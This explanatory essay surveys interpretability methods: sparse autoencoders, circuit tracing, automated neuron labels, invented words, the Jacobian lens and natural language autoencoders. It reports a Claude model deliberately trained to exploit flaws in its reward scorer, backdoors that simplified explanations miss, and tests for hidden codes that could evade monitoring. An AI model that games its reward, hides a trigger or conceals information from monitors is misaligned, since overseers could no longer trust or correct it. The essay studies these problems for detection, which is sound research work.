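In language models, the best-known explanations of adjustable length come from *sparse autoencoders*. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites an activation as a sum of features from a large dictionary, using only a few features each time. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, treat this as a message in two parts. The sender transmits the dictionary once and then, for each activation, says which features are present and how strongly. If L₀ is the number of features present, D is the size of the dictionary and B is the number of bits for each strength, the second part takes about

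L₀ × (B + log₂ D) bits

For one published autoencoder for GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, L₀ is 65, D is 25,000 and B is 7, which gives 1,405 bits per token. Sending the model's 768 activation values directly, at 7 bits each, takes 5,376 bits per token. The dictionary's roughly 19 million numbers would take another 134 million bits at the same precision, so the method saves space overall only after about 34,000 tokens.

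Ayonrinde and colleagues compare this with an extreme autoencoder that has one dictionary entry for every possible text of 128 tokens, so only one feature is present in each text. They calculate that it needs 13,993 bits per token, but they seem to have multiplied two numbers that their formula adds. Adding them gives about 2,006, so the extreme version still needs more bits. Its dictionary would also have more entries than there are atoms in the universe.

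Ayonrinde and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison isn't quite fair, because the alternatives recover all of the variance in the activations, while the autoencoder with 25,000 features recovers only 93%, leaving a residual of 7%. The 93% also measures how well the features rebuild the activations, not how well words describe the features. They treat the features themselves as the explanation and note that putting them into natural language is a further step.

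Researchers usually train sparse autoencoders to keep L₀ low because they assume that fewer active features are easier to read. But lowering L₀ can increase description length. Suppose that two properties each occur in 10% of activations, independently of each other. An autoencoder can have one feature for each property, or three features: one for the first property alone, one for the second alone, and one for both together. Using three features reduces L₀, the average number of features present, from 0.20 to 0.19, but lengthens the description slightly, from 0.94 bits to 0.95. If each property still occurs in 10% of activations but the two occur together in 9%, using three features shortens the description from 0.94 bits to 0.60.

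The two measures led to different dictionaries in an experiment with handwritten digits. Ayonrinde and colleagues trained autoencoders of different sizes to reach the same reconstruction error. Small dictionaries contained fragments of digits, and very large ones contained almost whole digits copied from the data. The shortest total description came from a medium-sized dictionary whose features looked like pen strokes. A large dictionary of memorised digits resembles the list of random exceptions, because it achieves the same accuracy without isolating the parts that different digits share.

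A feature dictionary describes the activations at one layer, but not how the model gets from one layer to the next. *Circuit Tracing*, which Anthropic's interpretability team published in 2025, uses features to describe that computation too. The researchers trained a *transcoder*, which imitates the neuron layers of an 18-layer language model using sparse features. They replaced those layers with it to make a "replacement model". For a given prompt, they drew an *attribution graph* that traces how features lead to other features and finally to the next word.

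Knowledge Atlas' *Circuit Tracing*, an outside summary of the work, reports that with the largest transcoder, the most likely next token matches the original model's on 50% of prompts. To make up the difference, graphs drawn with the open-source program *circuit-tracer* include "error nodes" alongside the features and the words of the prompt. An error node is the difference between what the transcoder and the original layer compute at some point. With the error nodes included, the graph accounts for the model's exact output on that prompt, just as the parity rule and a list of exceptions account for the whole table. But an error node has no interpretation. It is a list of numbers copied from the original model, and someone has to run the model again to get new ones for each new prompt. The method also takes the attention pattern for each prompt as given and doesn't explain it.

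Error nodes at least make the residual visible. A reader can see how much they influence an answer, and can distrust a graph in which that influence is large. A single score, such as 93% of variance explained, doesn't show whether the missing 7% matters for a particular answer.

### What the residual can contain

If the residual were only noise, a close explanation would stay close on new inputs. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) tested whether close explanations do so in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*. They trained small transformers on strings of brackets of 20 types, nested up to 10 levels deep. The models had to predict the type of a closing bracket, which depends on an opening bracket at least ten positions earlier. They then simplified the numbers that determine the models' attention, keeping only the directions in which those numbers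 varied most.

With just four directions, the simplified model matched the original's predictions nearly 100% of the time on bracket structures that had appeared in training. On new structures, the original was still almost perfect, but the simplified model's predictions differed considerably from it. Similarly, when strings were nested more deeply than any in training, a version with eight directions failed at depths 11 and 12, where the original succeeded. Someone who studied only the simplified models would therefore have underestimated how well the original handled new structures and deeper nesting.

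Another simplification led to the opposite mistake. Friedman and colleagues made the model attend only to the position with the highest score, which is close to what it normally does. This version agreed with the original in every test except the one with deeper nesting, where it did slightly better. The residual here contained a weakness of the original, which spreads some attention over the wrong brackets on deep strings. The simplification removed this fault, which a safety tester would want to find.

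Larger models trained to complete Java code had the same problem, and their simplified versions matched the originals less often on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java. The gap was widest when the model had to repeat a name from earlier in the code. Simplifying one attention component reduced the match rate on such names to 75% in Java and to as low as 61% in one of the other languages. Deeper nesting in Java made no noticeable difference, perhaps because real code contains other clues about which bracket comes next.

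Friedman and colleagues suggest that the strongest directions carry coarse information, such as whether a bracket is at an odd or even depth. This is enough for familiar strings. Finer distinctions matter only in harder cases and account for little of the variance, so a method that keeps the largest patterns discards these distinctions first. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) demonstrates this with a network that had learned one easy feature and one hard one. When only two directions were kept, the network could identify the easy feature perfectly, but did no better than chance on the hard one until at least four were present. The variance an explanation captures is therefore a poor guide to how much of the behaviour it captures.

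Friedman and colleagues studied small models and simplified one component at a time. They think that fitting the simplification to unusual inputs as well as familiar ones would close some of the gap, but this helps only if the researcher knows which unusual inputs to include.

The danger is greatest when someone has hidden the behaviour on purpose. A *backdoor* is a response that a network gives only when its input contains a particular trigger, and the last two exceptions in the ten-bit network could be one. The explanation that omits them is right on 99.8% of inputs, and someone who tests it on 100 random inputs has an 81% chance of missing both. In a language model, the trigger could be one phrase among more possible texts than anyone could try. The 26-bit explanation has almost no average error, and adding the 19 bits that identify the exceptions would not reduce the description length,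 but a user worried about backdoors needs those bits.

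## What words can name inside a network

The ten-bit network was easier to explain because the phrase "begins with 1101001" could replace a list of eight inputs. Large networks may rely on many patterns that people have no phrase for, so how well people can explain these networks depends partly on the words they have.

### Expressive power, vocabulary and the reader

Language could fail to describe a network because it can't express some facts at all, because it has no words for them, or because the reader can't take the description in. The first is the least serious worry, because computers store each activation to a finite number of digits and English sentences can contain numbers and formulas. For example, we could describe an activation of GPT-2 by writing "The first value is 0.37, the second is −1.20", and so on to the 768th value, with as many digits as needed. At ten values to a line,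 the description would take less than two pages.

A useful description replaces a network's numbers with words for what they represent, so it can mention only what its vocabulary covers. In *Neurons to Words*, Puglisi, Valdés and Metzger inspected the first layer of a network that reads handwritten digits and found that it responded to lines, corners, curves, patchy textures and crossings. They then trained a language model to translate the layer's 1,568 activation values into a list of shapes. The model could use only seven shape names, and "crossing" wasn't one of them, so it could not report a crossing even if the activations recorded one clearly.

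If people already have a concept, adding a word for it fixes a gap in the vocabulary. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) discuss harder cases in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*. English has no single word for the Dutch "gezelligheid", but a phrase about warmth and cosiness in company conveys most of it. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol, and its 37th move in the second game surprised top players. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that the program may have had a general concept behind the move that people don't yet understand. If so, nobody can paraphrase it, because nobody knows which familiar ideas to combine.

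Someone can still describe an unnamed pattern by listing cases, as with the eight inputs. A missing concept therefore usually makes the description longer, and how long is too long depends on how much the reader can take in.

### How neurons get labels

To find words for what a neuron does, researchers look for what its strongest examples have in common. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, automated this search. As Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, explain, the idea is to have one language model interpret another:

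1. An *explainer* model receives passages of text in which the neuron is strongly active, with the neuron's activation at each token.
2. The explainer writes a short label, such as "days of the week".
3. A *simulator* model receives the label and some text, but not the real activations, and predicts how active the neuron will be at each token.
4. The label's score is the correlation between the predicted and the real activations. It is 1 if they rise and fall in exact proportion and about 0 if they are unrelated.

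Bills and colleagues ran the simulatability test with a language model in place of a person. They used GPT-4 to label all 307,200 neurons in a version of GPT-2. According to OpenAI, which published the work, more than 1,000 labels scored at least 0.8, but the vast majority scored poorly. Most of the neurons with good labels were not very interesting, and GPT-4 wrote worse labels than people did. Scores improved when GPT-4 looked for counterexamples and revised its labels, and when more capable models wrote the labels. Scores were lower for larger networks, possibly because later layers are harder to explain.

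That early attempt used a model from 2023, but researchers still find labels by looking at the examples that produce the strongest activations. Gurnee and colleagues (2026) note in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* that each feature from a sparse autoencoder still has to be interpreted, either by someone who studies its strongest examples or by a program that describes it.

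### How a wrong label can score well

Even the best-scoring labels of 2023 were unreliable. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) tested the labels of 300 neurons, all of which had scored at least 0.8. They had a language model write sentences about things each label covers and checked whether the neuron was active. They also searched a large collection of text for passages that activated the neuron and checked whether the label covered them.

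The neurons were active in only 64% of the cases where their labels implied they should be, and the labels covered only 50% of the cases where the neurons were active. One neuron labeled "days of the week" was inactive on a sentence about Thursday but active on one about Philadelphia. The test is harsh because it counts any activation above 0, however weak, so a label that correctly describes only a neuron's strongest responses will score badly.

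The original score has the opposite fault. It used ten passages for each neuron, five chosen for their high activations and five at random. Huang and colleagues imagine a neuron that is active only at "2000" but has the label "year 2000 and 2001". Half of that label is wrong, but the score will reflect the error only if one of the five random passages contains "2001". If one passage in a thousand contains it, the chance of this is about 0.5%.

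Testing on strong activations also hides a neuron's other uses. Suppose a neuron's activation is 10 at "Shanghai" and 3 at certain legal terms, which are rare but ten times as common as "Shanghai". The five passages with the strongest activations will all mention Shanghai, and the five random ones will probably contain neither. The label "Shanghai" then gets a nearly perfect score, although ten out of every eleven words that activate the neuron are legal terms.

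A label may also name something that only accompanies what the neuron responds to. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron active at periods. The neuron might signal that the next word needs a capital letter, or it might help count sentences, and the label "periods" would fit either way. A neuron that counts sentences should ignore the period in "Dr.", but if the test passages contain no abbreviations, the test won't reveal that the label is too broad.

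Huang and colleagues tested whether the neurons did what their labels suggested by changing the neurons' activations while the network was running. They illustrate the method with a network that completes "The year after 2023 is" with 2024. They replace one neuron's activation with the value it has for "The year after 2000 is". If that neuron carries the year, the answer should change to 2001.

Huang and colleagues altered groups of neurons in experiments on tasks such as converting units and choosing verb tenses. Choosing the neurons by their labels worked about as well as choosing them at random, except in tasks with numbers, where the labels helped a little. Choosing neurons whose activations tracked the relevant words worked far better. In the first layer, the 20% of neurons that best tracked those words accounted for 80% of the effect on the output.

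Huang and colleagues found no task in which altering a single neuron changed the answer. This is evidence against neurons as units of explanation as much as against the labels. If hundreds of neurons together represent a number, even a perfect label for one of them leaves most of the representation undescribed.

Some labels were also too vague to test. It isn't clear whether "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods" includes question marks. More than 30% of the labels contained the phrase "related to", and food "related to" pizza could mean toppings or everything Italian. Huang and colleagues conclude that a programming language might be a better medium. Writing a program would force the author to decide about question marks, but so would writing a longer English label, and no programming language has a built-in command for recognising Italian food. The vagueness comes from keeping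 labels short, which is a problem in any language that people can read quickly.

### Words that only the model has learned

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim propose inventing words for what existing words describe badly. They argue that using an old word makes people more likely to see their own concepts in a network. A researcher who finds a "sentiment neuron", for example, may assume that it tracks what people mean by sentiment. A new term, such as "sentiment" with a subscript M for "machine", reminds the researcher that the match is probably inexact. New words can also combine with old ones, as "house" does in "houseboat" and "courthouse".

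Hewitt and colleagues concede that people may be able to describe any concept in existing words, but say that the descriptions could be too cumbersome to use. If they are right, new words only abbreviate what people could already say, but they can make a sentence about several unfamiliar concepts short enough to follow.

Researchers added a word to the vocabulary of Gemma, a language model from Google, to name what Gemma treats as a good answer. A language model represents each word as a list of numbers, called an *embedding*. The researchers trained only the new word's embedding and left the rest of the model unchanged. They had Gemma answer each question several times and score its own answers, then trained the embedding on the best and worst of these. When they used the new word to ask for "extremely good" answers, Gemma scored the results 3.8 out of 5 on average. For "extremely not good"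 answers, which included a refusal to provide a recipe for tiramisu, the average was 3.2.

People can use such a word without knowing what it means. The word gets them answers that Gemma rates highly, but they have to study those answers to learn which qualities Gemma rates highly. Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge that being able to refer to a concept is not the same as understanding it.

In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) trained new words for seven kinds of answer, such as very short or flattering ones. They then asked the model what each word meant, replaced the word in a prompt with the model's description, and measured whether the answers changed in the same way. In the table, 0% is the model's usual behaviour and 100% is the behaviour in the training examples.

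| What the word asks for | New word | Model's long description | Best one-word synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short answers | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| Flattering answers | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Average of all seven | 92% | 83% | 39% |

The long descriptions usually worked nearly as well as the invented words, while single English words did much worse. This fits the idea that a longer text can replace a missing word. The invented word for frequent use of "like" was an exception. It had its full effect on the model's answers, but the model's own description of it reproduced only a third of that effect. A model can therefore respond correctly to a word that it can't define well.

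Some definitions passed the test because they had the right effect on the model, but they would mislead a person. When prompted for synonyms of a word trained to produce single-sentence answers, Gemma produced "lack". Hewitt and colleagues then prompted Gemma for "a lack answer" to various questions, and the average length of its answers fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The median for Gemini, a larger Google model, fell from 37 sentences to 4. They call "lack" a *machine-only synonym* because it shortens both models' answers but doesn't mean brevity to people.

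People had chosen the seven concepts and could already name them, so they don't show that the method works for ideas foreign to us. Hewitt and colleagues came closer in another experiment, where they trained a word for answers that a stronger Gemini model would consider more probable, a property no ordinary English word describes. They could combine it with words for short answers and answers containing numbers. Giving the model a few examples of such answers instead of a new word generally failed.

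### Chess concepts that people could learn

The best evidence that people can learn a concept that originated in a machine comes from chess. Earlier researchers had found traces of familiar ideas, such as king safety, in chess programs. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim describe a 2023 study in which Schut and colleagues searched for concepts new to people in AlphaZero, a program that plays chess better than any person. According to Hewitt and colleagues, the researchers then succeeded in teaching these concepts to four grandmasters, each of whom had won a world championship title.

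The study shows that a concept can be alien to people and still be learnable. It doesn't show that people can learn everything AlphaZero uses, because Schut and colleagues searched specifically for teachable concepts and taught them to some of the world's strongest players. Hewitt and colleagues think the players' strength mattered, drawing on the psychologist Lev Vygotsky's idea that learners can acquire with help what lies just beyond what they can do alone. A beginner who doesn't know what a fork or a pin is would presumably have learned nothing from the same lessons.

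### What a model can put into words

Gurnee and colleagues approached the question from the other side. Instead of looking for words that fit a given neuron, they started from the model's vocabulary and looked for the pattern of activation that goes with each word. Their method, the *Jacobian lens*, has three steps:

1. Calculate how a tiny change in the activation at one layer would change the activations at the final layer, both at the current position in the text and at later ones.
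2. Average the result over many positions and 1,000 prompts.
3. Apply the model's own rule for turning final activations into a score for every token.

If h is the activation at some layer, the scores before final rescaling are

W · J · h

where J is the table of averages from the second step and W is the rule from the third. For each token, the lens thus gives one direction in the activations that makes the model more likely to produce that token at some point. The averaging separates a general readiness to say "spider" from whatever effect the same activation has in one particular sentence.

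Claude Sonnet 4.5 completes the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with 8. The lens shows "spider" in the model's middle layers, though the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When Gurnee and colleagues replaced the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed to 6, so the "spider" direction had helped produce the original answer.

These word directions make up a small part of what the model computes. Typically about 25 of them are active at once in the middle layers, and together they account for at most 10% of the variance in the activations. But they have a disproportionate influence on what the model reports. Gurnee and colleagues asked the model to think of something in a category, such as a sport, and then tried to change what it named. They split the model's representation of each concept into a part along the word directions,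 which held 6% to 7% of the variance, and the remainder. Swapping the small part for another concept's brought the new concept into the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the remainder.

Another experiment tested what the model does without the word directions. Researchers gave it a passage in Spanish and replaced the direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French". The model then identified the passage as French and, when asked for an author who wrote in that language, gave Victor Hugo. But when asked to continue the passage, it wrote fluent Spanish, and it still detected an inserted French sentence. The model also represented the language in another form, which the swap did not change.

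Similarly, the lens showed no numbers while the model continued a text and broke each line at about the right column. When the model was asked how many characters a line had, numbers appeared, and altering them changed its answer from 46 to 65. Removing the strongest word directions in many layers reduced accuracy on two-step reasoning questions to nearly zero, but hardly affected multiple-choice tests or judgements about whether a text was positive or negative.

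People can describe much more of a language model than the 10% found by the lens, which picks out only the words the model is ready to output. For example, "The model keeps track of how long the line is" describes, in ordinary English, a computation that ran outside the word directions. Gurnee and colleagues report that the sparse autoencoder features outside those directions mostly concern syntax and bookkeeping, which linguists and programmers have plenty of terms for. Variance is also a poor measure of importance, as the simplified bracket models showed.

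The lens also doesn't fully explain the part it covers. It lists single tokens, so "prompt injection" appears as two separate words, and a list containing "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't show how they are related. At some points the top words made no sense to the researchers, who could not tell whether they were seeing noise, a concept without a one-word name, or something real that they failed to recognise. Other methods, including natural language autoencoders, produce whole sentences, but they require more compute and carry a greater risk of confabulation.

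### Whether understandable means simple

Some people think that discussions of interpretability make human understanding sound more mysterious than it is. They believe an intelligent person can understand anything that isn't too complex, as long as there is a way to predict what it does without working through every step. Linear algebra would have seemed alien to a hunter-gatherer, but students learn it every year. They therefore think the "alien concepts" that worried Ayonrinde and Jaburi are just complicated.

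Several of the cases above support this. The grandmasters learned ideas that no person had taught them. "Lack" is baffling as a synonym for brevity until someone counts the sentences, after which one line explains it. Dennett's program for "random" numbers showed that the condition about prediction is also needed.

But how complex something is depends on the language used to describe it. Mathematicians who use Kolmogorov complexity can usually ignore the length of the translator between two languages, but a human reader has to learn the translator. Someone who doesn't know the relevant algebra has to learn it before they can understand the account of the rearrangement networks, and a concept unlike any that people already have might take much longer to learn.

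So the view is plausible as a claim about what people could eventually learn, though nobody has shown that it holds for everything in a large network. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim doubt that it holds when one meaningless word in a prompt drastically changes the response. There may be no way to describe such cases that is shorter than listing them, in which case complexity is the only problem, or they may follow a pattern that no one has thought of.

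Simplicity also doesn't help people find the right concept. The rearrangement networks had a compact structure, but two groups of specialists missed it before Wu and colleagues found it.

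## Text that can be turned back into a network's internal state

People can overlook far more in a large language model than in the rearrangement networks. In May 2026, Anthropic published a method that has the model itself search for a description. One copy of a language model describes an activation in English, and a second copy tries to rebuild the activation from that description alone. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) calls this pair a *natural language autoencoder* (NLA). Comparing the rebuilt activation with the original tests the description, because a text that leaves out too much can't produce a close copy.

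### From activation to text and back

The process has three steps:

1. The model under study reads some text, and the researchers record its activation at one layer and one position. They rescale this list of numbers to length 1 and call it h.
2. The *verbalizer*, a complete copy of the model, receives a fixed prompt with instructions to describe a vector. In one place, where the prompt would normally have the embedding of a word, it has h. The verbalizer then writes four or five short passages, up to about 500 tokens in total.
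3. The *reconstructor*, a copy of the model that ends at the layer h came from, reads these passages and nothing else. A learned linear formula converts its activation at the last token into a guess at h, written ĥ.

Training reduces the average squared distance between the two:

L = average of ‖h − ĥ‖²

The reconstructor learns in the usual way, through many small corrections. The verbalizer produces words, which can't be adjusted by small amounts, so it learns by reinforcement. It writes several descriptions of the same activation, and training makes it more likely to write descriptions like those that led to the smallest reconstruction errors.

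L does not reward readable text. In early experiments, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues started from plain copies of the model, and some runs degenerated into garbled text while the reconstructions kept improving. They now take two precautions. The first is a *warm start*, in which Claude Opus 4.5 reads thousands of snippets and summarizes what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each. The verbalizer learns to produce these summaries from the activations, and the reconstructor learns the reverse. The second is a penalty that grows as the verbalizer's word choices drift from those it made right after the warm start.

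These precautions keep the text in English, but they also affect its content. The summaries are one model's guesses about another model's processing, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the summaries introduce unknown biases.

### What the reconstruction score measures

The score is the fraction of variance explained. If h̄ is the average activation,

FVE = 1 − L / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

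Suppose guessing h̄ every time gives an average squared error of 0.5, and the rebuilt activations have an average squared error of 0.15. The FVE is then 0.7. For two vectors of length 1, a squared distance of 0.15 means an angle of about 22 degrees. That is close in a space with thousands of dimensions, where two random directions are almost always nearly perpendicular.

After the warm start, the FVE is usually 0.3 to 0.4. Further training raised it to 0.6 to 0.8 for the NLAs that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues evaluated. Each doubling of the number of training steps adds roughly the same amount. For Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, raising the FVE from 0.38 to 0.71 took a day and a half on 16 processors.

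Some reconstruction error is expected because the text contains less than one bit for each number in the activation. Five hundred tokens are roughly 375 words, or about 2,250 bits at 1 bit per character, while an activation of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, has 3,584 numbers. The reconstruction can still be good because the reconstructor already has the weights that produce such activations and needs the text only to identify which one. The FVE measures how closely the reconstructor can recover the activation from the text, but a person who reads the same text can't rebuild any of the numbers.

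A high score doesn't require an explanation either. The reconstructor contains the early layers of the model, so the simplest way to help it would be to quote the input. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained on inputs longer than the description could be, so the verbalizer can't copy everything, but it does sometimes quote whole sentences. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) tested quotation alone by training a reconstructor for another small model, Qwen3-8B, on just the last 12 tokens of the input, with no description. It reached an FVE of 0.64, compared with about 0.8 for an NLA whose verbalizer received the activations at 12 consecutive positions.

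An FVE of 0.7 therefore doesn't mean that 70% of the statements in the text are true, or that a reader has learned 70% of what the activation contains. As with the simplified bracket models, it also doesn't show whether the missing 30% matters.

Each NLA also reads only one layer, and its explanations can depend on which layer that is. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied a version of Claude that Anthropic had deliberately trained to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers. The model had learned about these flaws from documents describing an invented Oxford study. Explanations from an NLA for a layer just before the middle of the model mentioned the flaws and sometimes named the study. Explanations from NLAs for a layer two thirds of the way through mentioned particular habits the model had picked up, but not what those habits had in common.

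### Testing for a hidden code

The verbalizer and the reconstructor train together, so they could develop a code in which the text looks like English but the real information is in the order of the passages or in odd word choices. To test for this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues altered the text before the reconstructor read it. Shuffling the passages, paraphrasing them or translating them into French reduced the FVE only slightly, and the reduction didn't grow during training. Shortening the text to two or three sentences reduced the FVE substantially, but shortening also removes ordinary information.

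*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026), a draft paper, repeated the check on a released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B. A language model that had no part in the NLA's training reworded the descriptions. The typical rewording moved the rebuilt activation 2.1% of the distance to the one rebuilt from a description of a different conversation. Shuffling the individual words moved it 15.2%, which is somewhat expected because word order carries meaning in English. But one rewording in twenty moved it more than 25%, and nobody could tell which ones from reading the text.

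The results are good evidence against a code in the wording, but weaker evidence against a code made of false statements, because a faithful paraphrase or translation preserves a false statement. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) found codes made of false statements in small synthetic NLAs, which described stories and market scenes made by filling in a template. Dingeto knew the true content of every blank, so he could count how often the reconstruction depended on a false word. He found this dependence in all five runs of standard training.

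To confirm that these words were a private convention, Dingeto gave the same descriptions to a second reconstructor that had never seen the pair's output. For the blanks where a code had formed, the share of words that the reconstruction depended on fell from 53–89% to 8–23%. The second reconstructor still used the true statements, so the drop was not simply due to it being worse at using descriptions. This test would also be useful on large NLAs, since paraphrasing can't replace it.

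### Changing the text to change the answer

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested whether the content of a description is related to what the model does next. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model completed it with a line about a starving rabbit. At the line break, before the model wrote the second line, the NLA's description mentioned a rabbit many times.

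The researchers edited this description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". The reconstructor turned both versions into activations, and the researchers subtracted one from the other to get a direction Δ. They then added Δ to the model's real activation at the line break:

h → h + α ‖h‖ Δ / ‖Δ‖

The number α sets the strength of the change. When α was large enough, the model stopped ending the line with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The edit worked about half the time. Some of the other completions were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

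Since the edited text contains the word "mouse" many times, Δ might only make that word more likely, whatever the model had planned. A second experiment avoids this problem. A user asked for a random odd number, but the model's instructions included a formula that rewarded even numbers, and Claude Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even one. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the NLA's description and steered the model with the difference. This produced odd numbers more often than steering in a random direction did, although the edit hadn't introduced any number. The result is fragile, because small changes to the prompt alter the model's behaviour, and the experiment doesn't seem to work through Anthropic's public interface.

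Both experiments show that words in the description can correspond to something in the activation that influences the answer, but not that the rebuilt activation can replace the real one. When the researchers replaced the activation at the line break with the one rebuilt from the edited text, instead of adding the difference, Claude Opus 4.6 didn't change its rhyme. The same replacement worked on Claude Haiku 3.5, using an NLA for the layer where earlier research had located the planning.

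### False claims about the input

A *confabulation* is a fluent claim in a generated explanation that is false about the thing being explained. NLAs produce many, and the easiest to catch are about the text the model was reading. When a model read a passage about Korean historical records, one NLA's explanation named a royal chronicle that the passage didn't mention.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that such errors usually have the right theme but the wrong details. Claims about the general subject were more often true than claims about specifics, such as quotations. A claim was also more likely to be true if it appeared in the descriptions of several neighbouring tokens. When the researchers deleted claims one at a time, deleting a true claim typically harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one. They therefore expected training to reduce the number of false claims, but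 the number stayed roughly constant.

Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) repeated the training on three open models in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* and got a worse result. As the FVE rose, the descriptions contained more unsupported claims, contradictions and unfinished sentences. In four NLAs that Anthropic released, 76% to 93% of the claims were unsupported or contradicted. A language model judged the claims by a strict standard, under which a claim fails if the input doesn't mention it. It is unclear why the error rate rose here but not in the original study, since the models and the judges both differed.

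One of their examples suggests how false details can survive. The input explained that Jonn Hart's real name was Di'Jonn Grizzell. The NLA's description correctly said that the text was giving someone's real name, but offered "Kristopher Ellis", "Scott Gellell" and "Tracy Ellzell". All three names are wrong, but each contains "ell", as "Grizzell" does. A reconstructor could use them to infer that a person's name containing "ell" had just appeared, which may be most of the information it needs to rebuild the activation. A vaguer description, such as "a surname ending in -ell", would have been true and perhaps just as useful, but training doesn't reward the verbalizer for marking the rest of the name as unknown.

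### Identifying a state without describing it

Šekrst and Geld (2026) object to this test in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, arguing that a text can identify an activation and still be wrong about what the activation does. Similarly, a witness who knows nothing about the crime may describe a suspect's shirt well enough for the police to find the right person.

A description of an internal state might have two clauses. The first says that the state becomes active at words such as "sorry" and "unfortunately", which identifies the state. The second says that the model is deciding to soften bad news, which gives the state a role, but the reconstructor may not need this clause to rebuild the activation. If someone deleted the second clause, or replaced it with the claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class, the score would change only as far as the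 edit changed the rebuilt activation, regardless of whether the clause was true.

The small network f, whose output is its first neuron minus its second, shows why. If we change the minus to a plus, both neurons still have the same values for every input, so any description of them gets the same reconstruction score as before. But the second neuron used to stop the output from rising, and now it makes the output rise twice as fast. What an activation does depends on the weights that come after it, which the reconstruction does not use. The verbalizer is a complete copy of the model, so it contains the later weights and may be able to describe an activation's role correctly, but it gets no reward for doing so.

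Šekrst and Geld interpret the deletion experiment the same way. Deleting false claims related to the topic affected the reconstruction more than deleting unrelated false claims, as one would expect if the reconstructor responds to how closely a claim relates to the topic. True claims would then help only because they are usually the most closely related. They also point out that all the deleted claims were about the input, so the experiment didn't test any claim about what the model was doing.

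They accept that the rabbit and reward edits changed the model's behaviour, but attribute this to the steering. The reconstructor produced a different activation from the edited words, and the researchers learned what that activation did by watching the model's answers. A false description that produced the same activation would have scored as well. This seems right, and it means the objection applies only to the reconstruction score. The edited text also supplied the direction for the steering, so an NLA can make steering experiments easier to run, though its reconstruction score can't replace them.

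Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, provide some evidence that descriptions follow the content of an activation closely. They used analogies such as "man is to king as woman is to queen", and did arithmetic on the activations for the first three words:

king − man + woman

The verbalizers had been trained only on single activations, not on such combinations. Even so, across four models, their descriptions named the missing fourth word 80% to 87% of the time and almost never mentioned the subtracted one. In cases where the third word's activation alone never led them to mention the answer, the combination still did at least 77% of the time, so they were not simply associating from the third word. This makes it harder to dismiss the descriptions as plausible guesses about familiar inputs. But the main objection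 remains, because the result concerns what an activation represents, not what the model uses it for.

### A test with one false claim

Denamganaï tried to measure the gap between identifying an activation and describing it accurately. The test treats the NLA's description of an activation as true and compares it with other texts. The reconstructor produces an activation from each text, and the test selects the text whose activation is closest to the real one.

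The true description beat descriptions of other conversations in all 320 comparisons. It was also compared with copies of itself in which one claim had been made false, for example by changing "trademark" to "copyright" in a mention of trademark compliance. It beat these copies 60.2% of the time, which is hard to distinguish from the 50% expected by chance, given a standard error of 6.7% and only 35 conversations.

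This is because changing one word barely affects the reconstruction. The table shows how much each kind of change to the text increased the average distance between the reconstructed activation and the real one.

| Change to the description | Added error |
|---|---|
| One word swapped automatically | 0.05° |
| One claim falsified | 0.06° |
| Light paraphrase, all claims kept | 1.78° |
| Description of another conversation | 23.86° |

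The true description in slightly different words therefore did worse than a false one in almost the same words. Dingeto reached a similar conclusion with another method, by changing specific claims one at a time in descriptions of web text from a released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B. The reconstruction detectably depended on only about 2% of 1,517 claims. That is a lower limit, because the method often misses real dependences. The figure may also be low partly because many of the details were not in the activations to begin with, since simple probes could recover specific facts from them only about a third as well as the general topic.

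Denamganaï's test assumes that the NLA's own description is true, a serious weakness that he partly acknowledges. Lek and colleagues found that 92.6% of the claims from the released NLA for this model were unsupported or contradicted by the input. If the original claim was already false, replacing it with another false claim does not test for truth, and the result should be near 50%. The experiment also used a single NLA, and a language model judged which rivals differed in meaning.

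All the falsified claims were about the conversation, so anyone can check them by reading it. Denamganaï considers them the easy case, because a person who can't tell which of these claims are true has no reason to trust claims about the model's plans. But the draft doesn't test claims about plans, and an activation might represent a plan more distinctly than a detail from earlier in the text. The test shows only that the reconstructor responds strongly to which conversation a text describes and very weakly to a change in one claim, so a good score for the whole text doesn't show that each sentence in it is true.

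### Checking descriptions by other means

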